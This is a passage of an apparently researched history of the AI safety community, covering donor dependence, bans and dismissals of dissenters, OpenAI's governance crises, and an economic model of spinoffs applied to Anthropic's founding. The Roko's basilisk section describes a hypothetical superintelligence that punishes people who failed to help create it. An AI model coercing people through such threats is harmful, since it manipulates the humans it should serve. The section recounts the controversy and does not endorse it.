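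### Nonprofits with very few donors

Organizations that never took investors' money still depended on a few rich donors, who could stop giving at any time. Peter Thiel gave MIRI more than $1 million, then stopped in the mid-2010s and later mocked the people around MIRI as opponents of technology. MIRI survived because other donors replaced him. In 2021 an anonymous supporter gave it cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, on condition that it spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2025. The condition limited MIRI's freedom but also gave it several years of secure income.

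Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers. In 2017, $30 million was still enough to gain influence over OpenAI, but Microsoft's first investment two years later was more than 30 times larger, and no charity working on AI safety could match it.

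Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly offered safety groups an alternative to Open Philanthropy. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $132 million by the end of June, to AI safety and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse also affected groups that had already received their money:

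- ARC, Christiano's research group, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.
- The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for records of the payments.
- Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism groups, agreed to repay about $27 million.

Open Philanthropy could not easily fill the funding gap, because much of Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta shares, which lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. It paused most new grants in this area for about a month and then became choosier about what it funded.

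Anthropic came out of FTX's collapse much better than the charities did. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic kept the money because FTX had received shares in exchange, which the managers of the bankruptcy sold to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A charity gives its donor nothing that creditors can sell, so the creditors may ask for the gift back.

A solvent donor can also harm the groups it funds by withdrawing support. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several kinds of work, including projects to build the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, lost its largest funder and had to ask the public for $3 million.

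Anthropic's founders may become the next very large donors, since they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Their donations could make safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz, but many groups would then depend on people who made their fortunes from a company they are supposed to criticize. METR could not take the money under its current rules.

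## How organizations treated dissenters: bans, dismissals and splinter groups

A donor who dislikes what an organization is doing can stop giving, as Peter Thiel did with MIRI. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, arguing or voting. Employees and forum members can choose either, but the organization can also force them out by dismissing or banning them.

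Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, and the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. He concluded that easy exit can weaken protest from within, and that some managers are glad to see their critics go. Complaints work best when the people making them could leave and their departure would hurt the organization.

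Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move a child from a bad state school to a private one still have to live among the people the state school educated. Similarly, a researcher who quits an AI company for fear of a catastrophe would still be exposed to it. That exposure is a good reason to stay and argue long after someone in an ordinary job would have quit. Hirschman warned that it can also keep people too long, because the worse the organization gets, the more they feel needed.

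### Richard Loosemore and the SL4 list

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AGI researcher, was banned in 2006 from SL4, the mailing list on superintelligence that Yudkowsky ran, after a quarrel about a psychology experiment. He also disagreed with SIAI's assumption that an advanced AI would maximize a utility function. He thought such a machine would be too unstable to reach human intelligence, and that other designs might be both stable and safe.

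Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter on errors of judgement. It described a study in which students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They then chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. That answer breaks a basic rule of probability, p(A and B) ≤ p(A), because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

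That May, Loosemore (2006) replied in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that the students had probably inferred more than the question stated. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "bank teller" as the alternative to "feminist bank teller" usually means a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the students made no mistake. Loosemore argued more broadly that AGI researchers who treat human thought as bad probability calculation may miss the more powerful things it does.

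By August the argument had turned to Loosemore's competence. Loosemore had tried a similar puzzle on himself, got it wrong, and offered this as evidence that useful mental habits were at work. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that this was the standard explanation, found in any introduction to the subject. Loosemore had also named psychologists to show that he knew the research. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, Mike Oaksford, whom Loosemore counted as an ally, and Phil Johnson-Laird, whose work Loosemore had criticized. He found no papers by either in the field and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed.

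Each was partly right about the psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the Linda problem, had also tried a version in which the plain option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the error rate fell to 57%. Loosemore's explanation therefore accounts for some of the mistakes, but most people still erred when the wording ruled out his reading. He had evidently not seen this result. In the copy of his argument reposted on 26 August in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he says that his interpretation would need testing and that somebody might already have tested it.

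That remark also counts against the charge of dishonesty, for which Yudkowsky banned Loosemore before the end of the month. People who bluff about their expertise don't usually volunteer that they may have missed the key experiment. Yudkowsky himself had written on 25 August that he would not say Loosemore was "bluffing", because Loosemore knew too little about the field to bluff about it.

Loosemore gave his version in a 2012 comment on Karnofsky's critique of SIAI. He said that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context and banned him just after Loosemore offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute. Yudkowsky then told the list to stop discussing the matter, according to Loosemore, who called SIAI "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, said Loosemore had been banned for dishonest messages.

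People who had been on the SL4 list in 2006 disagreed about who had won the argument, but several thought the ban was excessive. One thought Yudkowsky was basically right but found the punishment disproportionate, since another member had wasted people's time for years without being banned. Another recalled that traffic on the list fell for months afterwards and that many members moved to a new list started by Ben Goertzel. A reader who later went through the archive judged that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but was "somewhat dishonest", or at least very imprecise.

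The worst thing about the ban was that Yudkowsky was both the moderator and the person Loosemore was arguing with. Even if Loosemore deserved to be banned, nobody could tell whether Yudkowsky was protecting the list or ending a debate he was tired of.

Loosemore's claim about dissent in general is weaker. By 2012 he was complaining that LessWrong's readers voted his comments down so far that the site hid them. Muehlhauser answered that the site collapsed any comment scoring below −3, that anyone could open it with a click, and that readers had often upvoted his own disagreements with Yudkowsky. Karnofsky's critique was far more damaging to SIAI than anything Loosemore had written, and LessWrong's readers loved it. Loosemore replied that SIAI wanted Karnofsky's money. This doesn't explain the votes, since many of the site's readers had no connection with SIAI, but it has some merit, because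 Karnofsky could steer donors away from SIAI and Loosemore had nothing it needed.

### Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not done all they could to create it. The punishment would not change the past, but under a decision theory popular on the site, a machine might still carry it out, because people who predicted it would have been more likely to help. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so by this reasoning reading the post was itself dangerous.

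Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post with an angry comment, and LessWrong prohibited discussion of the idea for about five years. He did not rely on the obvious reply that a machine gains nothing from the threat if people refuse to act on it. He later explained that he had not thought Roko's version worked, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it. He also saw no benefit in letting readers look for a version that did work.

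Some readers who had seen the post agreed with Yudkowsky, and Roko reportedly came to accept that spreading the idea was dangerous. One defender of the deletion estimated that about half the regular readers had seen the post and that the vast majority of them accepted the decision. Critics answered that nobody could calculate a blog post's effect on the fate of the world, so the same excuse would justify deleting almost anything. They also disliked having to take Yudkowsky's word for a danger they were not allowed to examine.

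One user threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by one in a million if the deletions continued, and then claimed to have done it. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a thread about the aftermath, another user calculated that one millionth of the world's population was about 6,790 people, so the protester was claiming to have killed that many on average. A second critic, who also found the censorship offensive, proposed something close to Hirschman's scheme, in which users would argue peacefully for a change of policy as long as they could discuss the censorship openly, and would all leave if moderators began deleting that discussion too.

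Moderators didn't go that far, and there was no mass departure. But the deletion failed at its main purpose. "Roko's basilisk" became the most famous thing posted on LessWrong, largely because someone had tried to suppress it. Journalists were still explaining it years after the site dropped the ban.

### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. It recruited from the same circles as MIRI and CFAR, and ran the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. Anders hoped that a small team could use his theory of psychology to remove their own mental obstacles and become capable enough to steer the world's future.

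Anders dissolved the original organization in 2019, when its research groups were in conflict. He continued to lead a much smaller Leverage, which studied how scientific fields begin. Little was publicly known about life inside the old group until October 2021, when a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account. Curzi, who said she needed years to recover, described sessions in which colleagues and managers probed one another's minds for hours. She also said that some members came to fear that hostile mental influences could pass between people, and that leaders had power over their subordinates' income, housing and friendships all at once.

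She also said that, as the organization dissolved, members were pressured to accept an agreement limiting what they would tell outsiders. As a result, people who had already left were still reluctant to criticize the organization.

Other members remembered Leverage differently. In a long essay that December, a former manager writing as Cathleen defended the project, saying that people who mostly meant well had attempted something difficult, and that hostile rumours had also harmed members. In 2022 Leverage published the findings of its own inquiry, which reported a wide range of experiences, a few of them very bad. Leverage was investigating itself, so the findings deserve some suspicion. But the accounts are compatible, because the research groups worked separately and the worst stories came mostly from the ones experimenting on psychology.

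Leverage had no forum moderator deleting posts and no public dismissals. If Curzi is right, it had little need for either, because someone whose employer, landlord, therapist and friends all belonged to the group stood to lose a great deal by leaving and took a risk by complaining. Curzi's account soon prompted Jessica Taylor to write about secrecy at MIRI.

### The Zizians

The blogger Ziz LaSota moved to the Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI safety, and attended CFAR's workshops. LaSota came to believe that the people running MIRI and CFAR had abandoned their principles, and gathered a few followers, most of them vegan and many of them transgender. Critics, and later the press, called the group "Zizians", a name its members never used.

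On 15 November 2019, four of them, wearing robes and masks, blocked the way into a retreat centre in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion. They handed out leaflets accusing the two organizations of betraying their mission and mistreating transgender women. People at the site thought they were under attack. A caller reported a gun, and a large police force arrived while children from another group were still on the grounds. Deputies found no gun but arrested all four, who later sued over their treatment in custody.

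The protest was an extreme way of voicing dissent, by people who no longer had standing in the organizations they were addressing. It lost them whatever sympathy they still had in the wider community. In August 2022 someone reported that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay. An obituary appeared, but LaSota was alive.

Six people connected with the group, or in conflict with someone in it, then died violently:

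- In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who had been trying to evict them over unpaid rent. Lind, whom they ran through with a sword according to prosecutors, shot two of them and killed Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters. Prosecutors charged two other tenants with attempted murder and also with responsibility for Borhanian's death.
- That New Year's Eve, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter, an associate of LaSota's, has denied killing them, and by late 2025 nobody faced charges for it.
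- On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder.
- Three days later, a traffic stop in Vermont became a gunfight in which a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Ophelia Bauckholt, were the dead. A federal grand jury indicted Teresa Youngblut, who pleaded not guilty, for Maland's murder.

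Police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two others that February on trespassing and weapons charges. By the end of 2025, no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings, and prosecutors had not charged LaSota with them. Claims about who was responsible, who planned what and whether LaSota directed anyone were still allegations.

The group's ideas are one possible explanation for the violence. LaSota's blog argued that a rational person should never give in to coercion, whatever the cost, and someone who took that literally might let a quarrel over rent turn deadly. Anna Salamon, who helped found CFAR, told NBC News that believing AI will bring either utopia or everyone's death already takes people part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

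But tens of thousands of people have read the same essays about AI and decision theory, and almost none has hurt anybody. The known facts also suggest more ordinary causes. Lind was evicting his tenants, and the Vermont shooting began when officers stopped a car. The group was isolated, poor and increasingly afraid of the police. To show that its beliefs caused the killings, prosecutors would need messages or testimony in which the people responsible gave those beliefs as their reason. There is even less evidence that MIRI or CFAR caused the violence by excluding LaSota.

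### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's board was supposed to give internal dissent real power. Its directors had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted to do so. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday. Only one of the four directors who had voted against him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, credits Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, with negotiating Altman's return amid fears that OpenAI would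 break apart.

Musk had once told OpenAI's other founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. In 2023, the staff's threat to leave overturned the board's decision to fire Altman within five days. The threat worked because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft had made it easy for them to leave. Loyalty may not have been the only reason employees signed the letter supporting Altman, though. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if he didn't return.

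The board stayed silent, so people guessed. Reuters had reported on a secret project to build an AI capable of higher reasoning, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for two days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

Sutskever's deposition in Musk's lawsuit, made public in November 2025, supports Shear's account. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until the board's membership made it possible. Much of his evidence came from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He said the process was rushed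 because the board was inexperienced.

Toner gave more examples in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had found that the previous board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or finances. The firm concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

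These findings are more compatible with Toner's account than they seem. A board may dismiss a chief executive because it can't trust him, even if it hasn't proved misconduct that requires dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't compare the full review with Sutskever's memo. The directors probably had better reasons than they gave at the time, but they needed the employees' support and had told them almost nothing.

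Sutskever testified that OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. The deal could have reversed OpenAI's most important split by putting Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. According to The Information, Sutskever said Anthropic initially responded with "excitement". He said he was very unhappy with the idea, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This account comes from a single participant, who opposed the merger.

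### Aschenbrenner, Leike and the exit agreements

In April 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking information. On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything he thought sensitive. The detail OpenAI considered confidential was its planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

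He thought the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he had written to the board the year before, complaining that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the personnel department had given him a warning over it. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Both sides agree that he gave a document to outsiders, so OpenAI had a formal reason to dismiss him. Only its personnel files could show whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

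Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned on 14 May, within hours of Sutskever announcing his departure. His first statement was only "I resigned". Three days later he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time of the promise. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do.

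Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. According to Hetzner, he praised Altman, Brockman and Murati, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, and mentioned a project that mattered to him personally. The project turned out to be Safe Superintelligence.

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Friendly farewells from that spring are therefore weak evidence of what departing employees thought of OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, refused to sign the agreement. He said that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

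Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature. His denial may be honest, since executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare, but if so, he had not read documents that could silence his critics. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

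The agreements penalized former employees for criticizing the company. Former employees of an AI company may be the most useful critics the public has, because they know what happened and no longer need a promotion. Hirschman, by contrast, mostly wrote as if people stopped mattering to an organization once they left.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize the companies over safety, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was crucial.

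### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI next dismissed safety researchers in a public dispute two years later. On 1 October 2026, it confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had found them handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had uncovered a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

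Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni answered in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They told NPR that the stated reasons were pretexts and that the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluators it had invited to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Aschenbrenner had said the same in his own case in 2024.

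They also wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. This possible "chilling" effect was the main point of *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, ABC News reported.

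The two versions overlap more than either side admits. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely and still frighten everyone whose job involves talking to outsiders. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since some of it would help attackers. It may also have legal reasons for not describing what each person did. But the accused can't answer an accusation of misconduct without details, and their colleagues can't learn from it what they are allowed to do.

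METR could supply some of the missing evidence by saying what Korbak gave it and whether any of that went beyond what the investigation needed. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for similar carelessness with a customer, an investor or a reporter.

In their letter, the three former researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in independent monitors, and its November agreements with outside assessors partly met that request. The letter may have made no difference, because OpenAI had always insisted that it was keeping the promise, and senators were pressing it too. If the letter did have an effect, the three had more influence after they left than OpenAI intended.

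### When removal ended the dispute

Removing someone usually ended the argument where it began but seldom ended it altogether. SL4 stopped discussing Loosemore, and Aschenbrenner wrote no more memos to OpenAI's board. But Loosemore was still arguing his case six years later, and the deletion of Roko's post brought the idea far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

Whether dissenters formed a new organization depended largely on how much it would cost and who would pay for it. A mailing list costs almost nothing, so Goertzel could start one as soon as SL4's members wanted somewhere else to go. Protest is also cheap, and the activists who left PauseAI or lost their places in it started Stop AI the same year. An AI company needs billions of dollars, so only people with established reputations could leave OpenAI and start a rival.

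Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo founded different kinds of organization after leaving OpenAI. Two months after his dismissal became public, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting AGI by about 2027. He then started an investment fund based on its forecasts, and within about a year the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Kokotajlo, who had resigned, started the AI Futures Project. By 2025 both men were publishing their own forecasts of when AGI would arrive, reaching a far larger audience than Aschenbrenner had when OpenAI wanted him to stop sharing its thinking on the subject.

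Altman's dismissal is the clearest case of someone who didn't need to start a new institution because the threat of one was enough to get him reinstated. Microsoft was ready to employ him and nearly everyone who worked for him. No safety researcher has had that kind of support. When several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, customers and investors hardly reacted, and the company raised $6.6 billion that October. In Hirschman's terms, the researchers were like the railway's most demanding customers, whose departure did the managers little harm and spared them some complaints.

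By early December 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had not announced an organization of their own. Two months is too short to draw much of a conclusion from, and they may not want to start one, since evaluators such as METR already do the kind of work they were defending.

These cases also make removal seem to backfire more often than it does, because disputes that end with a quiet departure are much less likely to appear in archives or newspapers. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researcher Pavel Izmailov along with Aschenbrenner, but Izmailov said little about it in public, and few people remember that he was involved. Until OpenAI gave up its exit agreements in May 2024, nobody outside the company could have known how many others had, in effect, been paid to stay quiet.

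## Did strategy or personal conflict cause the splits?

Economists studying older industries have also asked whether strategic disagreements or personal quarrels lead people to leave and found rival companies. The founders of Intel, AMD and Chevrolet had all quit or lost their jobs at another company in the same industry.

In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), the economists Klepper and Thompson compared the histories of spinoff companies and built a mathematical theory to explain them. In their theory, colleagues receive different signals about the best plan and discuss them, but can't fully persuade each other. If the remaining disagreement is large enough, one of them leaves to carry out the plan the others rejected.

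A typical case is Olds Motor Works, an early leader in American cars. Ransom Olds gave up control to a wealthy investor, Samuel Smith, who knew little about manufacturing. The two clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and in 1904 Olds lost his position and founded Reo. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer left because the Smith family had at the last minute withdrawn support for their new four-cylinder car.

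### How the model works

1. A firm has to choose a plan, x. The best possible plan is θ, which nobody knows. The firm's value is v = A − (θ − x)², where A is its value under the best plan. Missing by twice as much costs four times as much.
2. Each manager i sees some evidence and forms an estimate of the best plan, θᵢ, with an uncertainty (variance) of σᵢ.
3. The managers tell each other their estimates, which brings them closer together. If they all knew how good everyone's evidence was, they would end up agreeing completely. Klepper and Thompson therefore suppose that one manager has better evidence than the others, who can't tell. They treat this person's opinion as one among many.
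4. The firm adopts a weighted average of the estimates, x = Σ ωᵢθᵢ. The weight ωᵢ is manager i's influence, and the weights add up to 1.
5. Manager i expects the firm to be worth E(v) = A − σᵢ − Δᵢ², where Δᵢ = θᵢ − x is that manager's disagreement with the plan. Leaving would not reduce the uncertainty, so Δᵢ² is what the manager expects to gain by running a separate firm.
6. The manager leaves as soon as Δᵢ² ≥ k, where k is the cost of founding a firm.

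Suppose five managers with equal influence are deciding how many of every ten employees should work on safety. At first, four want one and the fifth wants nine. After they talk, the four want two and the fifth wants seven. The firm adopts the average, (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 7) = 3. The fifth manager is now 7 − 3 = 4 away from the plan, so she thinks the firm loses 16 units of value by following it. Although the discussion closed more than a third of the gap between her and the others, she leaves if founding a new firm takes 12 units and stays if it takes 20.

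Then a new chief executive takes over and doesn't listen to her. The plan drops to 2, her disagreement rises to 5, and the loss rises to 25. She now leaves even if founding a firm costs 20.

### Five regularities, and what they leave open

Klepper and Thompson wanted their model to explain five patterns that researchers had found in industries including cars, semiconductors, lasers, tyres, disk drives, law firms and wine. Not every pattern holds in every industry.

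- The chance of a spin-off rises until a firm is about 14 years old, then falls.
- Spin-offs are more common around the time when another company buys the firm or a new chief executive arrives, especially if the buyer or the executive comes from outside the industry or the firm.
- Better-performing firms produce more spin-offs.
- Better-performing firms also produce better-performing spin-offs.
- Spin-offs do better than other new firms, and about as well as established companies that move in from related industries.

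OpenAI fits these patterns well. It was five years old and led the field in language models when Anthropic's founders left, and it had gained a new chief executive and a very large investor in the previous three years. But personal conflict could produce the same patterns. A new chief executive can upset people without changing the strategy, and investors are more willing to back people from a famous company.

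The case studies don't separate the two explanations cleanly either. Klepper and Thompson list "personal tensions" as the reason a top engineer left Intel to start Zilog, and they trace the origins of two car companies to a quarrel over patents. Some of their evidence comes from the founders themselves and has the same bias as testimony from people who leave AI companies.

Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point out that employees sometimes leave to continue with an existing technology because they think their company is wrong to switch to a new one. This matters for AI safety because many leavers accuse their old organization of abandoning its original purpose.

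### How Anthropic's founders came to leave OpenAI

The departure of Dario Amodei's group from OpenAI is the best-documented case. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reconstructed it for the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, after interviewing current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders. The Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted their article. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for his own account, published in *The Atlantic* that September. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarizes it in Chinese.

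In early 2016, before he worked for OpenAI, Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, the critic of SIAI who later joined OpenAI's board. Greg Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued there that AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought they should first tell the government about sensitive matters such as how fast AI was developing. Brockman concluded that Amodei and Karnofsky wanted to withhold information from the public, and he later saw the conversation as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

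Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The following year Elon Musk, its main donor at the time, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee's most important contribution. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched them leave one by one and thought the cuts were needlessly cruel.

That autumn, a policy adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilize the world order. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

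Roose's sources describe a proposal to auction AGI to governments. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take it from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights atrocities. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, the idea began as an international consortium that would develop AGI jointly and share the benefits. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Both sides may be describing the same discussions at different stages, but Amodei's email shows that he objected to a sale at the time.

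After Musk left in early 2018, Sam Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei promised to stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei felt this conflicted with Altman's promise to him.

The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford's research had led to the first GPT, and Brockman wanted to work on the project. Dario Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei said one of his reasons was that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

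Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a slide, and Amodei was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman made Amodei vice president of research and told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed not to disparage "projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

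A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. The Amodeis began shouting at him. In March 2020 Altman asked the leaders to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

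By late 2020 a group had formed around Dario Amodei. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. According to Roose, Amodei also asked for a safety veto over product releases, expecting Altman to refuse.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo about two types of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left within weeks.

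### Safety, trust and OpenAI's version

Anthropic's founders first explained the split in terms of safety. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models would also need alignment or safety. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) similarly traces the split to a disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization.

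Amodei has since talked more about the leaders' character. According to The Decoder, he told one interviewer that he left because he no longer trusted their sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026 he asked Emily Chang of Bloomberg why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). A summary of the full interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), lists distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving.

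In December 2020, OpenAI's public account of the departures was friendly. The company thanked Amodei and said that he and his colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Roose found that OpenAI employees privately call the Amodeis power-hungry and accuse them of warning about AI while speeding up the race. A former colleague complained that Amodei used safety as a shortcut to winning any argument.

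The friendly version is weak evidence, because the two sides had agreed not to disparage each other in public. Amodei's recent remarks are franker, but they come from a competitor. The *Journal* reports that Anthropic's staff describe the company's brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and a story about an untrustworthy Altman helps sell that brand.

### Weighing the two explanations

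The best evidence for a strategic split comes from before the worst quarrels. Three years before he left OpenAI, Amodei objected to selling AGI. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, he was pushing for reviews of dangerous information and hiding much of his team's code while OpenAI still encouraged researchers to share their work. Before anyone had begun training GPT-3, his safety team also worried that it might be AGI. That worry held up Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, for months, a delay that a personal quarrel probably doesn't explain.

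The fight over the language project, however, was about who would work on it, not strategy. Everyone involved thought the project was worth doing. The *Journal* also reports demands about people and rank, and giving Amodei a direct line to the board would not by itself have made OpenAI's models safer. In 2019 he considered moving to DeepMind, which suggests he wanted to get away from OpenAI's leaders at least as much as to found a different kind of lab.

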